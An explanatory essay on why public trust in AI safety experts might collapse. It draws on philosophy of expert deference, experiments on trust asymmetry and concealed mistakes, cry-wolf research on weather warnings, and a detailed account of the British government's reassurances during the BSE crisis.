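# Why public trust in AI safety experts could collapse and what would follow

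## What it means to defer to experts on risk

AI safety experts are people others rely on to judge the dangers of AI systems. Some work for the companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others work for government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, independent testing organisations such as the American nonprofit METR, universities or campaign groups. They produce risk assessments, which are reasoned statements of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessor is. The harms range from a chatbot giving a patient dangerous medical advice to a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that its makers can no longer control.

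The people who must act on these assessments can seldom check them, so they defer, which means they act on an expert's judgment without checking the reasons for it themselves. A minister has to decide whether to let a company release a new system, a judge whether a company ignored a danger it should have seen, and a parent whether a child may use a chatbot. Most of them could not follow the test results even if they had them. Willard (1990) argued in *Authority* that public decision-makers cannot escape this dependence, and that it creates a dilemma because deferring to an authority is usually reasonable but also tends to shut down debate. Herdy (2014) made a similar case about courts, arguing that theories of legal proof should allow that a judge may decide rationally while lacking intellectual autonomy.

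### Why laypeople defer, and when they may refuse

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people who always think for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who sometimes defer to others. He was replying to Kant, whose first rule for avoiding error was to think for oneself. Under that rule, deference can look like a lapse of reason.

Hardwig's argument involves an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who does not. B has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the merits of what A found, and may not even understand it. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, such as A's training, A's standing among people who know the field, and the fact that A has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. These reasons add nothing to the case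 for p itself. Hardwig still counts B's belief as rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more. Asking a third person, C, whether A is any good does not make B independent again, because B then depends on C.

This leaves the layperson, B, with very few grounds for refusing to defer to the expert, A. B may raise an objection, but only someone with A's expertise can say whether it is a good one. The exceptions Hardwig lists all concern A's character or situation: having an interest in the outcome, lying, refusing to admit a mistake because the admission would damage A's claim to special competence, covering for colleagues, and giving way to pressure from them. Such charges matter less among fellow experts, who can test a biased person's argument on its merits, as laypeople cannot. Because a minister relies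 on an evaluator's good faith rather than on the data, even excellent data will not restore the minister's trust once there is reason to doubt that good faith.

Hardwig also grants that a layperson may defer rationally and still believe something false. A failed assurance therefore does not by itself show that the people who believed it were foolish or that the expert who gave it was dishonest. Where even the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises only that the layperson suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose a view on some admittedly non-rational basis. AI experts disagree, often sharply, and a minister can rarely suspend judgment, since leaving a system on the market is also a decision.

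### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered this case and thought Hardwig was too quick to call the layperson's trust blind. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have for choosing between two rival experts: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

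A novice listening to two experts argue cannot judge their technical premises, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though a weak one, because a practised debater can give the same impression.

Counting heads is trickier still. Suppose an evaluator reports danger in 80 per cent of the cases where a system really is dangerous, and in 20 per cent of the cases where it is not. A report of danger is then four times as likely if the danger is real, and someone who started at even odds should now believe in the danger with a probability of 80 per cent. A second evaluator, equally accurate and working separately, multiplies the ratio by four again, to sixteen, and the probability rises to about 94 per cent. If the second evaluator simply repeats the first, the ratio stays at four and the second report is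 worth nothing. Goldman's general condition, for a first expert X, a second expert Y and a hypothesis H, is that Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman thinks shared influences are extremely common among people who work in the same field. Ten researchers who sign the same warning about AI, or ten companies that approve their systems using the same test, may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

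Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap need not mean dishonesty, since companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs. In AI, a company's own assessors know the system best but work for an employer that wants to sell it, while a campaign group that raises money by warning of a danger has a reason to find the danger large. An entire research community may also share a bias, for instance if it overstates its findings to win funds, and then agreement among colleagues no longer works as a check.

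That leaves track records, which Goldman suggests may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. People who know no astronomy therefore have reason to believe an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right. Some claims about AI can be checked this way within months, such as a forecast that the next model will find flaws in software unaided. A claim that a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe is much harder to check. An assessor who put the chance at one in a million would also expect no catastrophe, so years without one would barely help a novice judge which estimate was better.

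Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) describes how AI companies choose what to disclose about their models and how many governments let them set the terms.

### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Deference is a way of acting, while trust is an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them and relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. Most philosophers think trust also requires something beyond reliance, but they disagree about what it is. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes the two by what happens on failure. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, but a person who fails someone's trust has betrayed them or at least let them down. A government may well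 defer to a company's engineers without trusting them, because it has nobody else to ask.

Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and good motives that would justify trusting an expert, whether or not anyone does. Credibility is the degree to which people believe the expert. Writers on expertise sometimes confuse the two, and in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson faults other philosophers for inferring that because a group trusts someone, it should.

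This distinction is central to much of the British philosopher Onora O'Neill's work. She argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. As she put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Trusting the untrustworthy does damage, and so does distrusting the trustworthy. *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each: investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. By the same reasoning, a loss of trust in AI safety experts would be harmful if their work were sound, but overdue if it were not.

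People can doubt an expert's competence or motives. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) found that the many qualities researchers have linked to trust in risk managers reduce to about three: knowledge, concern for the public, and openness. Only knowledge is a matter of competence. A regulator might think a company's scientists are the best in the world and still doubt that they would report a result that delayed a launch, and greater skill would not settle that doubt.

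Motives and values matter even more when experts give advice. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) distinguishes believing what experts say from doing what they recommend. A patient with breast cancer may believe everything her doctor tells her about treatments but hesitate to follow the doctor's recommendation because she is not sure the doctor understands what matters most to her. Similarly, a minister could accept that a model helps novices with dangerous biology but reject advice to delay its release because the minister gives more weight to its medical uses. Bennett adds that agreement among experts can look to a community long excluded by scientific institutions like a sign that the experts share values the community does not.

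### Four ways a safety judgment can turn out

Any yes-or-no judgment about danger has four possible outcomes. Eiser and White take these from signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on whether people could detect a very faint light.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says "rain" | Hit: the walker takes an umbrella and needs it | False alarm: the walker carries the umbrella for nothing |
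| Forecaster says "dry" | Miss: the walker gets soaked | All-clear: the walker leaves the umbrella at home and stays dry |

A forecaster who predicts rain more often will have fewer misses but more false alarms. Reducing both takes greater skill at telling wet days from dry ones. Eiser and White distinguish this skill from the forecaster's leaning towards one answer or the other. The right leaning depends on how much harm each error does. Courts that presume innocence let some guilty people go so as to convict fewer innocent ones, which means accepting misses to avoid false alarms. Most patients would want a doctor who is looking for cancer to accept more false alarms so as to miss fewer cases. Experiments suggest that the public does not punish the two errors equally either.

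### When institutions stop deferring

Governments are usually at the end of a chain of deference. A minister relies on a regulator, the regulator on an outside evaluator, and the evaluator on what the company says about how it trained the system. If one of them proves unreliable, everyone who relied on them, directly or indirectly, can be discredited. Courts, legislators, insurers and firms that buy AI products join the chain at various points. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

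Opinion polls are a poor way to tell whether the chain has broken, because they average over the distinctions people draw in practice between one doctor and another, or between a sore throat and a heart attack. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, for example, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said so of journalists. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) proposed looking at conduct instead. People who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and most people who complain about the water companies do neither.

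O'Neill saw the limit of this test: where nobody can opt out, conduct is poor evidence of trust and equally poor evidence of mistrust. Large-scale AI risk is like that. A citizen who disbelieves every safety assurance still has to live alongside the systems. Institutions have more room to act, and at least five of their acts are visible from outside:

- An institution withdraws an endorsement, announcing that it no longer stands behind an assessment it used to cite.
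- It commissions its own assessment of a question that it previously left to others.
- It appoints a rival panel, with members from outside the circle that gave the earlier advice.
- It bans the product or activity, whatever the experts say about the size of the risk.
- It writes fixed rules into law, so that officials apply a set limit where they once waited for an expert's judgment of each case.

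Whether an act shows a loss of deference depends on its context. A ministry may order a second assessment out of ordinary prudence, and a ban is deference if the experts asked for it. The telling sign of lost deference is that something else now decides a question that the expert's judgment used to decide.

A collapse of trust here means a lasting fall in experts' credibility, across several groups, that changes what institutions do. A lasting fall is one that continues after news coverage of its cause has ended. A year is a sensible minimum, though any cut-off is a little arbitrary. The fall has to reach several groups, such as supporters of opposing parties, businesses and officials, because a fall within one camp may only show that the subject has become partisan. It also has to change what institutions do, because people can tell a pollster they have lost faith and carry on as before.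 Polls are still useful as an early sign, if only because elected politicians read them.

A collapse of trust can be limited to particular experts or topics. Baghramian and Panizza report in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust* that headline surveys show no general drop in trust in scientific experts, but that trust has broken down in particular areas such as vaccination and climate change. The public could likewise stop trusting company assessors while still trusting a government institute. It could also keep believing computer scientists about what AI systems can do but stop believing anyone about whether those systems are safe.

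## Which mistakes cost experts trust

Much of the research on how experts lose trust goes back to a questionnaire about an imaginary nuclear power plant. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described the study, in which he and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news events about the plant. For each event, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7. Half of the students (50.0 per cent) rated the effect 6 or 7 when the news was that people living nearby were less healthy than average, compared with 18.3 per cent when the news was that they were healthier than average. Slovic used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

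He gave four reasons for it. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens at a definite time, while good performance consists mostly of days when nothing goes wrong. People also give bad events more weight, and they find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Finally, distrust sustains itself, since people who distrust a plant's managers avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret whatever they do hear in the worst way.

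Slovic's percentages count only the most extreme answers. Eiser and White reanalyzed his data using every answer on a scale from −7 to +7 and found the same pattern. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good ones raised it by 3.07. The effects varied widely from event to event. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job did the most damage, while a serious accident that staff had brought under control did less than almost any other bad event. Among the good events, creating a local board with the power to close the plant raised trust the most.

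### What people believed beforehand

Slovic's students may have reacted strongly to bad news because it confirmed what they already thought of nuclear power. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) tested how much earlier opinions matter, using one survey about nuclear power and another about the food supply. Bad news affected trust, but so did people's initial opinions. Those who distrusted an industry at the outset trusted it less than other people did, whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear survey, they found bad news more informative than good.

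People who already oppose a technology may give bad news more weight than good either because people generally do or because bad news fits their views. Telling these explanations apart requires studying supporters and undecided people too. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food that included all three groups. People with firm views, for or against, interpreted events to suit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still counted for more than good. Slovic's principle therefore applies more narrowly, to people who are still undecided, and on a technology as new as advanced AI these could include many ministers.

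In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) told participants that a set of good and bad developments had occurred either in nuclear power or in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. The tendency for bad news to lower trust more than good news raises it was weaker for the drug companies. It reversed for policies, with a good policy at a drug company raising trust more than a bad one lowered it.

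Even in the nuclear industry, a good policy raised trust about as much as a bad policy lowered it, by 1.69 points compared with 1.68 on a scale that ran up to 3. Single events were asymmetric, with one bad event lowering trust by 1.55 points and one good event raising it by only 0.83. White and Eiser argue that a policy reveals more about the managers than one good deed does because it governs many occasions. People also treat a single bad event as revealing, even though it happened only once.

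### When losing trust faster is reasonable

A person with no bias towards bad news may still lose trust faster than they regain it. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that an assessor is competent, and thinks that otherwise the assessor is careless. Competent assessors' assurances of safety fail 1 per cent of the time, and careless assessors' fail 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

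odds after = odds before × P(outcome | competent) ÷ P(outcome | careless)

The observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the assessor is competent. A miss multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.20, or one twentieth, which leaves 0.45 to 1 and cuts confidence from 90 to 31 per cent. A correct assurance multiplies the original odds by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and raises confidence only to 92 per cent. After one miss, the assessor needs about 14 correct assurances in a row to bring the observer back to 90 per cent.

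A miss damages trust more than a correct assurance restores it, because even careless assessors are right four times out of five, so being right once is weak evidence of competence. The difference grows as failures become rarer. If competent assessors' assurances failed once in 10,000 cases and careless assessors' once in 500, a miss would still do the same damage, but recovery would take nearly 1,600 correct assurances, more than anyone who assesses rare catastrophes is likely to give in a lifetime.

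The effect of a mistake also depends on how confident the observer was beforehand. An observer who was 99.9 per cent sure of the assessor's competence would still be 98 per cent sure after the miss. Some of the persistence that Cvetkovich and colleagues found may therefore be sensible, at least where earlier trust or distrust rested on good evidence. The same arithmetic does not justify discounting good news merely out of dislike for the industry.

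### Mistakes admitted and mistakes concealed

Slovic's list mixed accidents, lies, good records and gifts to charity, so it could not show which features of a mistake reduced trust. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) separated these features by asking participants how each of eight events would change their trust. The events combined the four outcomes from signal detection theory (hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears) with whether the managers were open about what had happened.

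In the nuclear version that Eiser and White describe, the open false alarm was a shutdown in which managers warned local residents of an incident, but only the warning system was faulty. In the concealed false alarm, managers evacuated staff because they suspected a fire, found none, and did not tell the neighbours. In the open miss, managers admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which had then released toxic material.

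White and Eiser predicted that trust would fare better after correct judgments than after incorrect ones, after cautious judgments (hits and false alarms) than after judgments that all was well, and after openness than after secrecy. The last two predictions held. On a scale from −3 to +3, open events raised trust by 0.22 points on average, and concealed ones lowered it by 0.80. Hits and false alarms together raised it by 0.37, a much better result than for all-clears and misses. But being right made hardly any difference. Trust fell by an average of 0.19 points after correct judgments and 0.39 after incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

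Open false alarms were the main reason. They raised trust more than open hits did, even though the managers had been wrong, possibly because a hit also reveals that something at the plant really was dangerous. Concealed false alarms did not lower trust, but every other concealed event did, including the all-clear, in which managers had correctly judged that there was no danger. Trust fell heavily only after the concealed miss. It fell much less after the open miss, despite the toxic release.

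People seem to have judged the managers' motives at least as much as their skill. Shutting down a plant over a faulty sensor shows that a manager will put the neighbours' safety before production, while hiding a leak shows the opposite. The result may depend on who the mistake harms. In these stories, a false alarm shut down the company's plant and caused the residents little more than worry. Eiser and White did not expect people to be as forgiving of police officers who shoot a man they wrongly take for a suicide bomber. Openness also may not explain the whole difference between the open and concealed examples, because one involved a faulty sensor and the other a suspected fire. Still, White and Eiser found similar patterns with travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs.

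Bayesian reasoning gives another reason to punish concealment. An assessor who has hidden one miss may have hidden others, so their record of success is weaker evidence of competence. Suppose careless assessors in the earlier example hide half their misses. Outsiders then see them fail 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, and each apparent success multiplies the odds of competence by only 1.1. Raising the probability of competence from 31 per cent back to 90 would take about 31 apparent successes, compared with 14 if all failures were public.

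### From one expert to a profession

A mistake can also reduce trust in people who had no part in it. In one experiment, White and Eiser asked participants how much they trusted doctors, nuclear plant managers and computer support staff in general, before and after reading about particular individuals' conduct. When a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less.

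Eiser and White's explanation is that patients mostly trust a doctor they have never met because they trust the system that trains and appoints doctors, so one doctor's error is also evidence about the system. How far the distrust should spread depends on what caused the error. An error made because the doctor was drunk is little reason to doubt other doctors, but an error made by following a standard test that misses the disease is a reason to doubt every doctor who uses the test. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of error occurred. Similarly, someone who does not know the difference between METR's evaluators and an AI company's own staff may trust both less after a failure by either.

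Plant managers can also lose trust over accidents they were not responsible for. In Slovic's study, an accident at a plant in another state lowered trust in the local managers. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 1986, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Eiser and two colleagues happened to have just surveyed people who lived about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant, and they contacted the same people again after the accident. Opposition had grown, both to the existing plant and to building new ones. The shift was reliable but modest, and people's earlier views still predicted their later ones very well.

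### The limits of imagined events

The Chernobyl survey is a useful check on the experiments because it followed a real disaster. A participant who reads about a fictional manager hiding a leak has nothing at stake, has never relied on the manager, and hears no rival account from the company or its opponents. Participants are also predicting their own reactions, and they may do so badly. Someone who says their trust would collapse might be carrying on much as before a year later. Ratings taken minutes after reading a story cannot show how long a loss of trust lasts, or whether it would lead anyone to move house, refuse a vaccine or vote for a ban.

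Student samples are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in a whole country, because students are younger than most of the public and few have run a business or a government department. They can still show that a change in the story changes the answers, because chance differences between students even out across the versions. But they can't show how a minister with officials, lobbyists and an election to think about would respond to a mistaken safety assessment.

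Most of these experiments also presented mistakes one at a time. Eiser and White acknowledged this and expected that people who forgave one false alarm would not forgive several in a row.

### Repeated false alarms

Weather forecasters have worried about this for decades and call it the cry-wolf effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn produced the effect in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they decided whether to salt the roads, with advice from a computer aid. Salting cost $1,000 of imaginary money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a penalty of $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. LeClerc and Joslyn changed the number of false alarms by varying how high the chance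 of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salting. The temperature reached freezing on 18 of the nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Students trusted the forecasts slightly more when there were fewer false alarms, with the average rating rising from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale. They were most willing to follow the aid's advice at the two middle settings and least willing at the 40 per cent setting, where the aid missed most of the freezing nights. Very high and very low rates of false alarm both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Giving students the probability of freezing along with the advice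 improved both their decisions and their compliance. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the two researchers regarded the cry-wolf effect as real but moderate.

Tornado warnings are a harder test than the experiment, in which nobody was in danger. About three quarters of the tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms, and ignoring a correct one can be fatal. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with distinctly more false alarms, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Simmons and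 Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily, because the additional false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) provides direct evidence of how people respond to warnings. The researchers telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 episodes of severe weather and asked whether they had taken protective action. Residents of counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have done so. The researchers estimated that when the share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower. Yet residents seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings had been false,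 and these ratings did not predict whether people acted. The researchers acknowledged that they could not fully explain the results. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried took part, and counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to the opposite conclusion after surveying 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents estimated, on average, that 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, when the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The true figure did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, but those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. Of the respondents, 57.9 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while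 44.3 per cent said it would make them more critical of future warnings. They reported feeling relief and gratitude when a warning came to nothing, with no increase in anger.

These surveys are hard to reconcile, but their designs may explain part of the conflict. About 30 per cent of the people in Lim and colleagues' surveys lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, and the false alarm rate was nearly as high in most of the other counties. With so few places where warnings were usually right, an effect of false alarms would be difficult to detect. The encouraging answers about future warnings also describe intentions, and people can easily tell a pollster they will listen next time. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures do not depend on what people remember or intend. Together with the road-salting experiment, they make a modest cry-wolf effect more likely than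 none.

The effect looks much stronger in some places. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation alarm has gone off falsely several times. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time it sounds and waits for residents, but nobody comes.

People may see different mistakes in the same false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a forecast that had not come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. A forecaster who had good reason to expect a tornado can defend the first kind of warning by explaining what the radar showed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends this kind of openness to reduce scepticism. Yet at the time of Trainor's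 study, the National Weather Service had no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why, so people had to judge for themselves whether the forecasters had been unlucky or careless.

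## How repeated reassurance failed in Britain's BSE crisis

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers used feed containing the remains of other animals. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), an incurable disease that has mostly killed young people. The British government said for years that beef was safe, then announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably passed to humans.

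In White and Eiser's experiments, trust fell most when managers concealed a miss. BSE is harder to classify, because most of the findings that cast doubt on beef became public as scientists made them. But ministers and officials played down how little the scientists were willing to promise. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led an official inquiry that took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published 16 volumes in October 2000. Readers can use its records to compare what officials knew with what they said.

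### What the ministry knew at the start

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Its vets identified BSE in November 1986 and saw that it resembled scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for at least two hundred years without apparent harm, so if BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef was probably harmless too. But nobody knew whether it was, and experiments had shown that scrapie could behave unpredictably in a new species. In early 1988, a senior MAFF official told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

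Van Zwanenberg and Millstone use internal papers in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* to trace how MAFF handled this uncertainty. The ministry ordered its scientists not to discuss the disease with outsiders. The chief veterinary officer warned the minister that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and to foreign bans on British cattle. Officials also decided against making farmers report cases, partly because one of them feared the public would conclude that the ministry knew of a danger in meat or milk. The chief medical officer, the government's most senior doctor, first heard of BSE 17 months after MAFF did.

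Meanwhile, most of the cattle that fell ill went into human food. Vets had recorded about 1,200 cases by mid-1988. Ridding Britain of the disease would have meant slaughtering nearly every cow and would have cost £12 billion to £15 billion, but destroying only the visibly sick animals would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation. Officials recommended the cheaper measure in February 1988, but the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, turned it down. His private secretary recorded that he wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the policy would make the export position worse.

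### From "remote" to "perfectly safe"

The chief medical officer insisted on outside advice, and the government set up a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. On the day it first met, in June 1988, the working party called for the destruction of all visibly sick cattle, with compensation for farmers. Its report, published in February 1989, concluded that the risk of BSE spreading to humans "appeared remote". The report also said there was very little evidence to go on, and the implications would be "extremely serious" if its assessment was wrong.

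The second half of that judgment mattered as much as the first. If there were a 1 per cent chance that BSE could infect people, and if it would then kill one in 10,000 of Britain's 57 million inhabitants, deaths would be unlikely, but the expected number would be 57 (1 per cent of 5,700), enough to justify cheap precautions. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington reported in the London Review of Books that, according to Phillips, people lost sight of the warning and until 1996 cited Southwood as if he had established a scientific certainty. Phillips also thought it was a mistake to have no specialist in this family of diseases on the working party, whose organisers had wanted to avoid anyone involved in the dispute over what caused them.

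When the report came out, the government told the House of Lords that the report made clear there was no evidence of any link between BSE and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the most similar human disease, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. This was true, but it gave people almost no reason to think beef was safe, because such diseases take years or decades to cause symptoms. If people had begun catching BSE in the mid-1980s, hardly any would have been ill by 1989, so doctors could expect to see no cases even if beef was dangerous.

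Scientists also knew that cattle could carry the infection for years before they looked ill. Southwood's working party nevertheless proposed protecting only babies from eating the riskiest tissues of apparently healthy cattle. In *Restoring reason*, Jasanoff (2009) quotes Phillips's criticism that adults deserved reasonable precautions too. Southwood later explained that a wider ban had seemed a "no-goer" because MAFF already found the proposals revolutionary. MAFF banned brains, spinal cords and certain other offal from all human food in November 1989, after pet food makers had decided to remove them from their products. By one estimate, between the summer of 1988 and the ban, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

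Ministers told the public that science did not require this offal ban, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it kept all potentially infected material out of food. MAFF's scientists had told them that the ban would only reduce people's exposure. The ministry had chosen the banned tissues partly because butchers could remove them easily and they were worth little. It left out others, such as lymph nodes, that were very probably infectious.

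In 1990, vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat. Cats do not catch scrapie, so the case weakened the argument that BSE would behave like scrapie and spare humans. That year John Gummer, by then the agriculture minister, tried to feed a beefburger to his young daughter Cordelia in front of television cameras, but she refused it because it was too hot. The stunt could show at most that Gummer believed what he was saying, not whether BSE could infect people.

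The government now had a permanent panel of outside scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). In May 1990 SEAC told policymakers that they could not justifiably "state categorically that there was no risk to humans". On 7 June, Gummer assured MPs that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe". A draft SEAC paper written that year for the chief medical officer said that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. Officials suggested amendments, and one of them then told ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone.

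### How reassurance got in the way of precautions

Once ministers had called beef perfectly safe, any new safeguard implied that it had not been. In September 1989, officials discussed the danger that meat stripped from the bone by machines could contain bits of nerve tissue. They recognised the danger but saw that raising it would expose how illogical the planned ban was, and agreed to say nothing. Early the next year, the environmental health officers who inspected slaughterhouses asked for a rule that workers cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, to keep brain tissue off the meat. The change would have cost little, and ministers were inclined to agree, but a senior official persuaded them not to act. He argued that new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands about spinal cords, then nerves and lymph nodes.

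The reassurance also undermined the precautions already in force. When inspectors visited abattoirs unannounced in 1995, they found 48 per cent of them breaking the offal rules. A representative of the inspectors said they had been given the message that there probably wasn't a problem, and that the rules had looked like window dressing. This weakened the government's case more than ministers seem to have realised. Beef could be called safe because BSE did not infect people, or because slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts even if it did. As doubts grew about the first reason, the claim depended more on removing those parts, which nearly half of the abattoirs could not be relied on to do.

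Scientists who disagreed in public got a hostile reception. Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists at Leeds, argued that a disease that had crossed between species once might do so again, and a parliamentary committee disparaged Lacey in 1990. Phillips later found some of their conclusions extreme and others wrong, but also found that events had vindicated many of them and that the alarm they caused had done good. Public health doctors in Wales objected privately to the Department of Health's categorical statements about beef. An official there replied that the colleagues they were challenging were more senior and had "frequent access to the real experts". The doctors wanted to see the evidence and were capable of following it, so this reply was inadequate, though it might be fair to a layperson who could not follow the evidence.

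According to The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, ministers and MAFF officials decided on 7 December 1995 "to use SEAC to try to get the message across that beef was safe". SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, was invited to write to a newspaper, and his letter became the basis for a press conference a week later. He wrote that SEAC had "a high degree of confidence" that the beef in the shops was safe because of the measures the committee had secured. But doctors had begun to see an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young people that year.

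Three months later SEAC concluded that food contaminated with BSE was the most probable cause of these cases. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament on 20 March 1996 that there had been ten. The chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, ended a recorded message to the public that day by saying that he would go on eating beef "as part of a varied and balanced diet". Eating it was defensible by then, since the worst exposure had probably come before the offal ban, but the public had heard much the same reassurance when the risk was higher.

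### Whether the government deceived the public

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) states that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The inquiry concluded that ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and reassured the public to prevent an alarmist overreaction. It considered this campaign a mistake, and said the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. Officials did not conceal the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but they never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. Some of their statements implied that BSE could not infect people at all, because they did not mention that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses obeyed the rules.

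Phillips attributed this to fear of the public. In a passage quoted on emfs.info, a website about electric and magnetic fields, he wrote that ministers, officials and scientific advisers all feared that people "would react irrationally to BSE". The Independent noted that the report said of those in charge, "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Phillips described the official approach to information, from the first confidential memo in 1986 to Calman's message, as one "whose object was sedation".

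He also found that MAFF and the Department of Health had virtually delegated policy to SEAC. Scientists could estimate how infectious a tissue might be, but ministers should have decided how much danger to accept and at what cost to farmers. Letting SEAC decide allowed ministers to present political choices as scientific findings, and it tied the scientists' reputation to decisions outside their expertise. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, also told Parliament that officials sometimes failed to give advisers a complete picture of how well slaughterhouses were following the rules (Hansard, 2001).

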